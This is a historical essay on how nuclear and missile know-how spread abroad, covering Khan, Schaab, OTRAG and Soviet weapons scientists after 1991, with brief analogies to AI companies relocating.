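In 1954 the United States used the Allies' remaining powers over occupied West Germany to stop a German firm from selling three small centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil obtained them a few years later, after West Germany had regained the right to decide for itself. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission then looked for a more lasting solution. The agencies worried most that German and Dutch researchers were working on centrifuges openly, for commercial reasons, so any state could learn from them.

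In July 1960 an American team proposed that West Germany and the Netherlands classify their new centrifuge research, as Britain had already done. German officials feared that secrecy would make the work look like a bomb programme, which their country had promised not to have. They were furious when details of the talks appeared in an American trade journal. West Germany nevertheless announced in October that it would classify the research, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961.

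Several of those involved doubted this "gentlemen's agreement" would work. The British thought researchers had already published enough for someone to build an inefficient plant. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, thought that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but that "it is worth trying". Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, was more hopeful, because the practical know-how had not appeared in print. When a senator asked whether Brazil could copy the centrifuges it had bought, the AEC's director of classification similarly said it could not, because the Brazilians did not know how to make them.

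Union Carbide tried to estimate how much foreign knowledge would help a country build a centrifuge plant. The table gives its 1964 estimates of the time a country would need, with examples from its 1960 study.

| Type of country | Examples | Without knowledge of American work | With knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years |
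| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

By these figures, foreign knowledge would save an industrial country two or three years and would be indispensable only to a poor one. But the figures were forecasts, made before any poor country had tried to build centrifuges.

Secrecy was easier to maintain in the United States, where only 495 people held clearances for centrifuge information in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. In Europe the technology was becoming a business, and in 1971 British, Dutch and German partners founded Urenco to sell enrichment services (*Tracking the technology*, Nuclear Engineering International). The partners needed subcontractors with skilled staff.

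### A. Q. Khan's departure for Pakistan

One of these employees was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco's plant at Almelo, according to the anti-nuclear information service WISE. The Netherlands counts as the home state in his case, as the United States does in Qian's.

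In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, on his own initiative to offer his services, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). Late that year the Almelo plant asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days. He left the Netherlands in December 1975 and was working in a Pakistani enrichment laboratory by 1976.

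Khan took designs with him, along with what he had learned in more than three years at FDO. He was a metals specialist, not the leader of a centrifuge project, so the documents probably mattered more than his memory. Pakistan could also learn from them what it needed to buy. But Burr stresses that espionage alone could not have given Pakistan a nuclear capability, and that Khan and his associates depended on secret networks of foreign suppliers. Pakistan began buying components in August 1975, before Khan left.

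Suppliers were therefore probably the most important part of this transfer, though Pakistan needed the designs to use them as well as it did. Khan's plans came from an industry that already had working centrifuges. Egypt had also relied on foreign suppliers, but for a missile that did not yet work. Within a few years Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta.

Khan later became a supplier himself. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Historians still dispute how much time Khan's help saved Iran. Some of his associates were Europeans. A German court sentenced one of them, the engineer Gotthard Lerch, to five and a half years in prison (*Germany Convicts Khan Associate*, Arms Control Today). The Netherlands lost control of the knowledge when Khan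 moved to Pakistan, and he then passed it on to states that had never employed him.

### Surveillance, a trial and the CIA

Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan soon after he joined FDO because he asked technical questions unrelated to his work. The Almelo plant still gave him the German documents. According to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch political party SP, the security service already knew of Khan's activities when a co-worker, Frits Veerman, reported that he was spying. Surveillance alone did not protect the technology, because Khan kept his job and his access.

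In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of stealing nuclear secrets and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict because of procedural errors, and the Dutch government did not pursue the case, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Khan had been in Pakistan for more than seven years by the time of the trial. A valid conviction might have made travel harder for him, but it could not have recovered the designs.

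In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different reason for the inaction. He told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). A State Department spokesman declined to discuss events "long in the past" (Dawn, *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*).

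Accounts differ on when the CIA intervened. Lubbers said that the Dutch held back from acting against Khan in 1975 and 1986, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). The Carnegie Endowment dates the two American requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel gives similar dates, citing a New York Times report. The date matters because only a request in 1975 could explain why Khan was free to leave the Netherlands.

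Lubbers was in a position to know, but he was speaking thirty years later and had reason to want others to share the blame. A request in the 1980s would fit American policy at the time. The Reagan administration wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, a motive that did not exist in 1975. The National Security Archive has documented that the administration therefore kept aid flowing despite Pakistan's illegal nuclear purchases.

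The judge who had convicted Khan later asked for his case files and found they had disappeared from the court's archive. After hearing Lubbers, she suspected somebody had lost them on purpose. The disappearance is suspicious, but it does not show who was responsible. American officials probably asked the Dutch for restraint at some point, but the claim that they let Khan escape in 1975 is much less certain.

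### Iraq's German engineers

Iraq, which MacKenzie and Spinardi described as short of skilled people, hired foreign experts for its centrifuge programme, but only in the late 1980s. They came from MAN New Technology, a Munich company that had developed centrifuges. They worked from Germany and flew to Baghdad for meetings.

Karl-Heinz Schaab was a laboratory technician at MAN from 1970 to 1982. In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s* (Schaab, 2001), he wrote that he left MAN because he was dissatisfied with his situation. He was particularly bitter that his superiors had kept his name off valuable patents, according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* (exportcontrols.info), a case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. After leaving, he and his wife ran a small engineering firm that struggled to find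 steady work.

A former colleague, Bruno Stemmler, introduced Schaab to the Iraqis in 1989. Stemmler said he expected to become a professor in Baghdad and needed help with research. Iraq's first contract with Schaab was for armoured plates for three cars, worth about 500,000 marks. The contract gave Schaab a legitimate reason to deal with Iraqi officials, but he knew they were interested in centrifuges and hoped for more of that work.

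Schaab sold the Iraqis components and test equipment, gave them secret documents and explained how to solve practical problems. One Iraqi expert called him "very good with his hands". The Iraqis were under great pressure, and at a meeting in September 1989 one of them begged Schaab to sign a delivery schedule, saying that his superiors would otherwise cut off his head.

MAN staff had known since September 1988 that Stemmler was helping an Arab country with centrifuges. In July 1989 German police detained Stemmler and three others, questioned them for a day and released them without charge, and the men carried on with their work. One of them thought the police mainly wanted to know whether the men had filed the right export applications. Schaab recalled that officers spent only 15 minutes with him and told him that business with Iraq needed a licence.

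When American and allied aircraft began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its centrifuge programme had tested single machines for months but had produced no significant amount of enriched uranium. Inspectors later concluded that the team was close to being able to build and run a centrifuge with confidence. Skilled advice probably helped Iraq most, because it showed the Iraqis how to use what they had bought. Schaab's defence lawyer later wrote in the Institute for Science and International Security's *German companies' deliveries to areas of tension* that German firms had supplied know-how as well as machinery and saved Iraq research costs.

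Germany punished Schaab for the documents. A court had convicted him in 1993 of illegally exporting parts, which counted as a minor offence. After a senior Iraqi official defected in 1995, Iraq disclosed how much Schaab had done, and in July 1996 he fled to Brazil. Brazil arrested him that December, but its Supreme Court ruled in his favour in March 1998 and he went free. He was unhappy there and returned to Germany voluntarily, probably in September 1998. exportcontrols.info dates his return to September 1996, but he was in Brazil until 1998.

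Prosecutors charged Schaab with treason in 1999. They wanted the charge to cover a wide range of his help to Iraq, but the law was meant for people who spied for a foreign power, and he had acted only for money. The court limited the case to a set of secret documents and accepted that these alone were not enough to develop and manufacture a working centrifuge. The law was therefore easier to apply to the documents than to the other help Iraq needed to use them.

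Schaab pleaded guilty and received five years, but he served no more time in prison. The court counted each of his 15 months in a Brazilian jail as three because conditions there were so harsh. The resulting 45 months exceeded the 40 he would have been expected to serve, since German prisoners usually served two-thirds of a sentence.

An exit ban would have worked poorly unless Germany had been willing to stop ordinary business trips. The Iraqis met Schaab in Austria and at his own factory, so even that would not have ended all contact. A halted AI team could likewise advise a foreign developer without leaving home.

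### Could these states have managed alone?

Kemp argues that governments have greatly overestimated how much centrifuge programmes depend on foreign help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could block. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he disputes the belief that most countries can develop nuclear arms only if they can import the equipment.

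The evidence comes from the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and from interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, more than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. Kemp attributes this to the spread of industrial equipment that was state of the art in the 1950s but had become common by the 1970s and 1980s. In *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein draws a compatible lesson from Kemp's earlier history of the centrifuge, which is that the machine contained no single secret, only engineering problems that somebody had to work out.

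If Kemp is right, recruits seldom decided whether a state could build centrifuges, though they could still affect how soon it did. Libya, which failed despite help from Khan's network, is good evidence for his view. Kemp attributes the failure to Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions, and thinks the same may have been true of Iraq. In his view, the hard part now is running a research programme well, and a visiting expert cannot do that for a government.

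But a country that built centrifuges without foreign assistance may still have used foreign knowledge. Zippe's project at Virginia was unclassified and he had filed a patent, so later teams could learn that a simple machine worked and roughly what it looked like. The American team of 15 had his results to start from. Zippe may therefore have mattered a great deal because his work reduced the need for later countries to recruit foreign experts.

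Kemp's dates are also consistent with Khan having made a difference. Pakistan began its programme in the mid-1970s, when, by Kemp's account, the technical barrier was only starting to fall. It might have succeeded without him, but it would probably have taken longer. Some of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and never built a bomb, so they are an imperfect guide to what Pakistan could have done. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, admired Kemp's article but doubted it would end an argument that had divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

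The evidence supports Kemp more strongly for the years after 1980 than for Zippe's or Khan's time. Early on, one well-placed person could save a state years of work. As the information and tools became widely available, stopping such a person would have delayed a weapons program less. Kemp concludes that governments should focus more on why states want nuclear weapons, because they can no longer rely on withholding the technology.

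## OTRAG, a private German rocket company hosted by Zaire and Libya

OTRAG was a West German company that tried in the 1970s to build the first private satellite launcher. In 1976 Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, leased it a test range about the size of Iceland and gave it powers there that normally belong to a government. Zaire cancelled the lease less than three years later. The company then moved to Libya, which eventually seized equipment from its site.

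OTRAG's home state was West Germany, and its hosts were Zaire and then Libya. The Soviet Union, France and Angola were third states. Earlier hosts had hired individual engineers or taken them by force, but OTRAG arrived as a business with its own investors, hardware and contract. That makes it the closest historical parallel to an AI company that moves abroad.

### Kayser's cheap rocket

The engineer Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG in late 1974. *50 Years of OTRAG, the First Private Space Company* (Schwehm, 2024) describes him as a student of Eugen Sänger, whose Stuttgart institute had supplied most of Egypt's rocket engineers. Wolfgang Pilz, who had led the Egyptian team, later worked for OTRAG. Its chairman was Kurt Debus, whom the US Army had recruited with von Braun's group in 1945 and who had since run NASA's Kennedy Space Center. Von Braun also advised Kayser.

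Kayser wanted to build large rockets from many copies of one simple module. Each module was a tube 27 centimetres wide, made up of fuel tanks with a small engine at the bottom. The engine burned kerosene with nitric acid. Compressed air pushed the liquids into the engine, so the module needed no pumps, which are among the most expensive parts of a conventional rocket. The rocket steered by reducing the thrust of some engines, and a Volkswagen windscreen-wiper motor worked the controls. The largest version would have used 625 modules in four stages to lift ten tonnes into a low orbit. Kayser expected mass production to cut the cost of a launch to about a tenth of what was usual.

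The same simplicity worried governments, because a few modules carrying a warhead instead of a satellite would make a crude ballistic missile. The Soviet Scud burned similar propellants. OTRAG never flew more than four modules together.

### Why OTRAG went abroad

Critics claimed that OTRAG had left West Germany to get around the Brussels Treaty. Under the treaty, as amended in 1954, West Germany had promised its allies not to produce long-range or guided missiles on its territory, but the wording did not cover production elsewhere.

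The treaty had not stopped Kayser from working at home, however. The German Aerospace Center tested his engines at Lampoldshausen in 1972, according to DLR's *Engine test for the OTRAG rocket*. West Germany had expanded that site while it was trying to bring its engineers back from Egypt. OTRAG also kept production in West Germany while it launched from Zaire, and old cargo planes flew supplies from Munich. Moving only its launches would have done little to help OTRAG evade a ban on making missiles in Germany.

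The lack of a test range is a better explanation. West Germany was too densely populated for a company to drop spent rocket stages on it. Launching near the equator also had advantages. A rocket launched eastwards from there gains about 150 metres per second more from the Earth's rotation than one launched from Stuttgart, and needs less fuel to reach the orbit above the equator that most communications satellites used. Zaire offered empty land eight degrees south of the equator. Debus and von Braun opposed the choice because they feared Zaire might acquire missile technology from the site, but Kayser overruled them in 1975.

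### The agreement with Mobutu

Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, wanted to be the first African leader to have a rocket launched from his country. According to The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites* (2020), he also hoped the base would give him an advantage over hostile neighbours.

Sources disagree about the contract's date and length. The Week dates it to December 1975 and reports that Zaire could not end it until 2025. An article from the Paris magazine Jeune Afrique, translated in the US government's *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (JPRS, 1979), describes a 24-year lease signed on 26 March 1976. The March date is better supported, because the American journalist Tad Szulc, who quoted the contract clause by clause in 1977, gave the same date and length. The December date may refer to a preliminary agreement.

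The leased land lay in Shaba, the south-eastern province now called Katanga. Most accounts put its area at about 100,000 square kilometres, though Jeune Afrique's figure appears to be 160,000. About 40,000 people lived in the region.

Szulc's summary appears in the CIA's *Penthouse News Release on German Missile Range in Zaire* (1977), a memorandum with a magazine's press release attached. By his account, Zaire let OTRAG take any measures it thought necessary to exercise "full and complete power in the territory". The company could order Zairian citizens to leave and keep out anyone it considered undesirable. Zaire closed the airspace to all aircraft except its own and OTRAG's. Reason's *African Deception* (1978), an article that examined Szulc's claims, adds that OTRAG alone could discipline its staff and their families.

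In return, OTRAG promised Zaire $50 million a year, according to Szulc, or $37.5 million plus a share of revenue, according to *Jeune Afrique*. It also promised to launch a first satellite for Zaire, either free or at a 20 per cent discount. But Szulc reported that the annual payment was due only after a customer had paid OTRAG for a launch. *Reason* put the company's capital at $26 million, from about 600 backers, so it could not have made one year's payment until it had a working business. OTRAG never launched a satellite, so Zaire probably received none of the annual payment.

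### Three launches

OTRAG first launched a rocket from Zaire in mid-May 1977. It had four modules and climbed 10 to 15 kilometres before it began to tumble. The launch site was in Shaba, a province that had just emerged from an invasion. Rebels had entered Shaba on 8 March, and *Zaire Army Advances on Shaba Rebels* (1977) reports that Mobutu's army needed Moroccan troops to retake the town of Mutshatsha on 25 April.

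A second rocket reached about 30 kilometres around 20 May 1978. At about the same time, French paratroopers were fighting another rebel force at Kolwezi, roughly 450 kilometres to the south-west. OTRAG invited Mobutu and a German television crew to the third launch, on 5 June. The rocket went out of control within seconds and crashed near the Luvua River.

The failures left OTRAG with little to show a host who had wanted prestige, though they were to be expected in early tests of a new design. After the crash, the company postponed regular production until at least 1981.

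### Cruise missiles and Cold War propaganda

According to Jeune Afrique, Soviet satellites photographed the site four times in July 1977, and Soviet officials then leaked details of the contract. The magazine published the contract that August. East Germany accused the West German government of using OTRAG to build the long-range missiles that treaties forbade.

In December 1977 the American magazine Penthouse announced an article by Szulc that went much further. He claimed that West Germany was secretly testing cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Zaire, with American approval and as much as $300 million from its military budget. He also claimed the CIA had helped recruit the scientists.

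Very little evidence supports this. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft, usually with a jet engine, and has almost nothing in common with a cluster of liquid-fuelled rockets. Szulc relied partly on a photograph of a cruise missile over what looked like African terrain, which German exhibitors had shown at the Paris air show. He also argued that nobody needed to test weather satellites on a range of 100,000 square miles, as big as Colorado. The range was actually 100,000 square kilometres, or about 38,000 square miles, and his article apparently used the smaller figure when it was published.

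The CIA's reaction also counts against his account. On 28 December its director asked his staff to "confirm or deny" each allegation, which would be an odd request if the agency had helped to set up the programme. In the CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978), the director sent Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an assessment of OTRAG's work that Vance had requested only days before. *Reason* pointed out that the aerospace press had known about the supposedly secret company for years.

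Some of what the critics said was true. The contract gave a private company extraordinary powers. The West German government had paid grants for the rocket's early development between 1971 and 1974. Kayser's brother managed an aircraft factory for Dornier, a military contractor, and OTRAG reportedly exchanged experts with another large arms company, Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm. These links show that OTRAG belonged to the West German aerospace industry, but not that the West German military ran it.

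Western newspapers also printed weak claims. In May 1978 the Observer in London reported that East Germany was directing the attack on Shaba, apparently to stop OTRAG's tests. NZPA-Reuter's *Attack ‘aims to end rocket tests’* noted that the report gave no sources. Jeune Afrique made the more modest claim that Angola feared the rockets could hit its capital, Luanda, and wanted the rebels to make the base a priority target, though the rebels never reached it.

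### Expulsion from Zaire

The Soviet ambassador in Kinshasa protested formally to Zaire, while French officials asked Bonn for an explanation and doubted the answer. France had a commercial interest because it was leading development of Ariane, the European launcher that OTRAG hoped to undercut. It was also one of the countries that had sent troops to keep Mobutu in power.

Angola probably had the most direct influence. It supported the rebels who had twice invaded Shaba, and according to Jeune Afrique, it would not make peace with Zaire unless Mobutu dismantled the base. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Zaire to the Department of State* records that Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, had lunch with Mobutu on 20 August 1978. The telegram does not mention rockets, but Zaire suspended OTRAG's tests that month.

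West Germany wanted the company out too. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt was trying to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, and reportedly promised Mobutu another 100 million marks in development aid if he ended the lease. In the 1960s, Bonn had failed to pass a law to recall its engineers from Egypt, but it could still try to persuade the host government.

In December 1978 Zaire cancelled the contract without OTRAG's agreement, and the company left in 1979. It hoped to move to Brazil, but Brazil's government turned it down around the time of a visit by Schmidt. Jeune Afrique described OTRAG as practically bankrupt that April.

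It is unclear whether OTRAG would have succeeded if governments had left it alone. *The dictator's rocketeer* (2025) attributes its failure at least as much to opposition from West Germany, East Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union as to technical shortcomings. Political opposition plausibly explains the loss of the range in Zaire. But the company had flown only four of the hundreds of modules its largest rocket needed, and nobody knows whether a cluster of that size would have worked.

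### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, invited OTRAG to launch from the Sahara, about 600 kilometres south of Tripoli. The company moved there in 1979 or 1980 and launched its first rocket from the site in early March 1981.

Weeks later the American television network NBC broadcast a report on the company, described by Hudson (1981), who published a newsletter on commercial spaceflight. NBC had obtained memos that placed OTRAG's representatives at meetings where German arms manufacturers discussed new missiles for Saudi Arabia and other Middle Eastern states. OTRAG's president, Frank Wukasch, denied knowing about the meetings and demanded that the crew turn off its cameras. Executives from other firms confirmed that OTRAG had attended, but only off camera.

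Hudson had suspected that the company existed mainly to generate tax losses for its investors. He now thought it might really want to build a satellite launcher but had seen that it could make money from missiles. By then OTRAG had 1,500 investors to satisfy and needed another $20 million. Hudson was developing a cheap launcher himself, so he had some reason to criticize a competitor, but he admitted that the memos might not be genuine.

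American and West European intelligence services also reported that Libyan military officials were running much of OTRAG's operation. The company denied that its rocket programme was a cover for selling military equipment to Libya, Pakistan, Iraq and other countries. It stopped work in Libya in late 1981, as The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya* reported. According to FAS, the West German government had pressed it to leave, but Kayser himself reportedly stayed until the mid-1980s.

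This may explain why the launch records conflict. FAS counts one or two rather unsuccessful tests in 1981, while lists based on Kayser's claims contain fourteen launches in 1981 and 1982. Seven of those came after the company had supposedly stopped. Kayser may have continued with Libyan support, but nobody has independently verified the flights or their altitudes.

The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Chemical Milestones*, a chronology from an American group that opposes the spread of weapons, states flatly that OTRAG's engineers began work on a medium-range missile in 1979. FAS treats similar reports more cautiously. The Libyan military was very probably interested in the rocket, and the best evidence is its officers' role at the site. No one has proved that Kayser's engineers tried to turn the rocket into a weapon.

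Libya eventually confiscated the equipment that remained at the site without compensation, in 1983 according to the spaceflight website b14643.eu and in 1987 according to other accounts. The website's coverage favors Kayser and is not always reliable, since it attributes the end of tests in 1982 to an international agreement of 1987. According to the website, Libya could not continue the work without his know-how. This fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi found about tacit knowledge, although Kayser also had reason to claim that he had left nothing dangerous behind. FAS mentions a 1989 report that about 100 German engineers were developing a missile near the old site, which, if true, means that Libya had needed to recruit again.

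OTRAG launched its last rocket from northern Sweden in September 1983. The rocket reached only about four kilometres, and the company closed in 1987. That year the United States and six other industrial countries agreed to restrict exports of missiles and related technology through the Missile Technology Control Regime. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) presents OTRAG as an early example of the problem the regime addressed, in which a private company's civilian product could also serve as a weapon.

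### How far OTRAG could rely on its hosts

OTRAG had no practical way to hold Mobutu to its lease in Zaire, even though Szulc described the lease as non-cancellable. The company's powers over the territory depended on Mobutu's goodwill, and its investors had no army or friendly government to defend them.

The generous terms may have made the lease harder to keep. After Jeune Afrique published them, critics could portray OTRAG as a colonial power and accuse Mobutu of giving away part of his country. A smaller range under ordinary Zairian law would have given the company less control, but its opponents would have had less to attack.

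Mobutu also had little to lose by cancelling. OTRAG had paid him little or nothing and had crashed a rocket in front of him, while West German aid and peace with Angola mattered a great deal to him. He might have resisted longer if the company had been earning him $50 million a year, but even then he could not easily have defied France, which had sent soldiers to save his government only months before.

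Mobutu stopped hosting OTRAG because he needed other states' support. Gaddafi depended much less on Western governments, so Bonn put pressure on the company instead. OTRAG was vulnerable because its legal home, its president and most of its investors were still in West Germany. Kayser could stay in Libya after the company withdrew, but then he had no government behind him when Libya took the equipment. Gaddafi could take it because he had less need of other states' support.

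## Keeping Soviet weapons scientists from foreign recruiters after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, tens of thousands of people knew how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them, and their government could barely pay them. Western governments feared that states such as North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya would hire some of them. Russia, where most of them lived, tried to stop its specialists from leaving. The United States, the European Union and Japan paid for civilian research to give them a reason to stay. West Germany had used job offers to bring its own engineers home from Egypt, but here much of the money came from abroad.

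### Unpaid experts in closed cities

The Soviet Union built its nuclear weapons in closed cities, which did not appear on maps and required official permission to enter or leave. Residents received free housing, as well as higher pay and better food than people in the surrounding regions, according to *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001), a Carnegie Endowment report. After 1991 these privileges disappeared, and nuclear experts sometimes went months without pay. Many chemical and biological weapons institutes had almost no state funding from the beginning of 1992, according to the Stimson Center's *Toxic Archipelago*.

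Estimates of how many specialists might interest a foreign recruiter varied widely. Zinberg's *The Missing Link* (1995) gives a range of 2,000 to 6,000 nuclear experts, and many more counting the engineers who assembled weapons. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) puts the core of Russian research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at 10,000 to 20,000 people, and adds 40,000 to 50,000 others with useful knowledge. The larger figures came from the International Science and Technology Center, which would pay many of these people and so had some reason to define the group broadly.

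A few specialists approached potential employers themselves. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that he made a similar offer the following year to the president of Kalmykia, a region of Russia, apparently without success.

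### The missile engineers at Sheremetyevo airport

The best-documented recruitment attempt involved the Makeyev Design Bureau in Miass, a city in the Urals. Its engineers had designed submarine-launched missiles and Scuds, and North Korea was building and exporting its own versions of the Scud. In February 1992 a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting specialists in Miass. He posed as a government official but worked for North Korea and offered wages of $1,500 to $4,000 a month, according to CNS's *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. In August ten of his recruits travelled to North Korea to check that the offer was genuine.

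On 15 October 1992 Russian police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. Police stopped a second group on 5 November, bringing the total to 64. IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, dates the arrests to the summer of 1993 and includes family members in the total. The 1992 date is better supported, because Russian news agencies reported the arrests in February 1993.

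The authorities held the first group for two months at a rest house near Moscow and then let them return to Miass. Georgy Kunadze, a Russian deputy foreign minister, threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, and in January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile or nuclear specialists. That November Russia announced that it had expelled a North Korean diplomat, Major General Nam Gae-wok, for organising the recruitment.

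A Russian defence-industry expert blamed the affair on low wages. Rubtsov's false identity may also have helped him, since engineers who thought their government approved of the work would not have seen themselves as defectors.

Dozens of people from the same design bureau were leaving through the same airport, which made them easier for the police to catch. Yet the ten who made the trial visit in August had got through. An engineer travelling alone would have attracted less attention, and one who faxed drawings would not have needed to travel at all.

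CNS also lists reports that Russia stopped nuclear physicists on their way to North Korea. One report mentions ten people and another 36 at Khabarovsk airport, which reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea. The evidence for these cases is much weaker than the evidence about the missile engineers. Tikhonov describes the Miass case as the only known attempt by a large group of missile experts to leave.

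Experts disagree about whether other Russians reached North Korea. A leaked memorandum from the Russian General Staff stated that 160 Russian scholars had helped its missile and nuclear programmes since the mid-1980s. But the Soviet Union was assisting North Korea in the 1980s, so the figure does not measure how many left without permission. In the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests*, the analyst John Pike said the paper trail ended in the early 1990s, while others believed Russian help had continued.

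Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, compared launches, photographs and designs, and concluded that Russian engineers appeared to have supported the programme directly. This is plausible, but North Korea could also have learned from Russian documents and hardware. Analysts cannot determine from a resemblance between missiles how many engineers went, or whether the Russian government sent them.

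### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programmes, claimed that an outside expert had given Iran important help with work relevant to a nuclear weapon. Other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute until 1989. Danilenko denied helping Iran's nuclear programme and said that his work at the institute had not involved nuclear weapons.

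Danilenko was known for using explosions to make tiny synthetic diamonds for industrial use. Some nuclear weapons also use precisely timed explosions to squeeze the fissile material from all sides. He could have taught Iranian engineers a civilian technique that they later applied to weapons research, with or without his knowledge. His visits to Iran alone do not prove that he meant to help build a bomb.

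Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, argues in *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) that American programmes to employ former Soviet weapons scientists would have missed Danilenko. The programmes covered only people who still worked at their institutes, and he had already left his.

### How the International Science and Technology Center worked

The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in November 1992, according to Kazinform's *ISTC to be headquartered at EXPO complex in Astana*. It opened in Moscow in 1994. Its first executive director, Glenn Schweitzer, later wrote that 39 countries had taken part and called it "an amazing experiment" (Schweitzer 2012).

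The ISTC paid for civilian research projects, mostly at institutes in Russia and other former Soviet states. It helped scientists develop proposals, approved projects and monitored the work. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* states that the centre was intended for scientists and engineers who knew about weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. Participants earned money for project work, and their institutes received equipment and help with overheads. A physicist could stay in the same city, and often in the same laboratory, while doing civilian work.

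ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives totals of more than $1.6 billion, 4,500 projects and 80,000 grants to scientists, including work outside Russia. That is about $20,000 per grant, though the money also covered equipment and other costs. The number of grants exceeds the National Research Council's highest estimate of 70,000 Russians with relevant knowledge. The centre must therefore have given some people more than one grant, paid people in other countries, or paid people who had little to do with weapons, and it probably did all three.

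The founders expected the Russian economy to create enough civilian jobs within a reasonable time, which would have made the grants temporary. Nearly a decade later, it still had not.

Ukraine had also inherited missile and nuclear specialists, and it founded a similar centre in Kyiv with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The American government also ran its own programmes as part of Cooperative Threat Reduction, a wider effort to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the effort is also called Nunn-Lugar, after the two senators who championed it.

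The US Defense Department worked mainly with factories and institutes that made conventional weapons, hoping that successful conversion there would encourage others. The Energy Department paid for community projects and new jobs in the closed nuclear cities, on the theory that weapons experts would be less tempted to leave if their families lived better. Another of its programmes helped set up a centre in Moscow to teach nuclear weapons researchers new skills, according to VOA's *Soviet-Era Nuclear Scientists Find New Opportunities to Expand Skills* (2003).

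### Russia's withdrawal

Some Russian officials distrusted foreign research money from early on. In a leaked 1995 document that Zinberg describes, Russia's counterintelligence service accused Americans of using George Soros's International Science Foundation, another source of grants, to steal Russian ideas and inventions. Russia's science minister and many leading scientists rejected the accusation.

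From about 2006, Russian officials said the ISTC had finished moving underemployed weapons scientists into civilian work. They no longer wanted a foreign aid programme that gave outsiders access to the national security establishment. According to The Moscow Times (2011), Russia's strong economic growth over the previous decade also made the programme look obsolete.

Foreign governments could pay Russia's weapons scientists only as long as Russia let them. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC in August 2010, though the Moscow office worked until July 2015, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The secretariat moved to Astana, in Kazakhstan, a member since 1995. The centre's mission also widened, and ISTC (2022) describes it as reducing the spread of dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge worldwide.

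### What the scientists said about leaving

Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration, surveyed people in five closed nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises, including the one in Miass. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 per cent of employees earned less than $50 a month and 58 per cent of experts had to take a second job. One respondent said of working abroad, "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

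*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a later survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. It focused more narrowly on whether scientists would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and whether Western grants affected their willingness. Ball presented the results in a lecture, which the Wilson Center summarised in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*.

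| Survey | Who answered | What they would do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov | Experts in nuclear cities | Like to work outside Russia | 14% |
| Tikhonov | Missile experts | Like to emigrate | 25% |
| Tikhonov | Missile experts | Work in another country's military complex | 21% |
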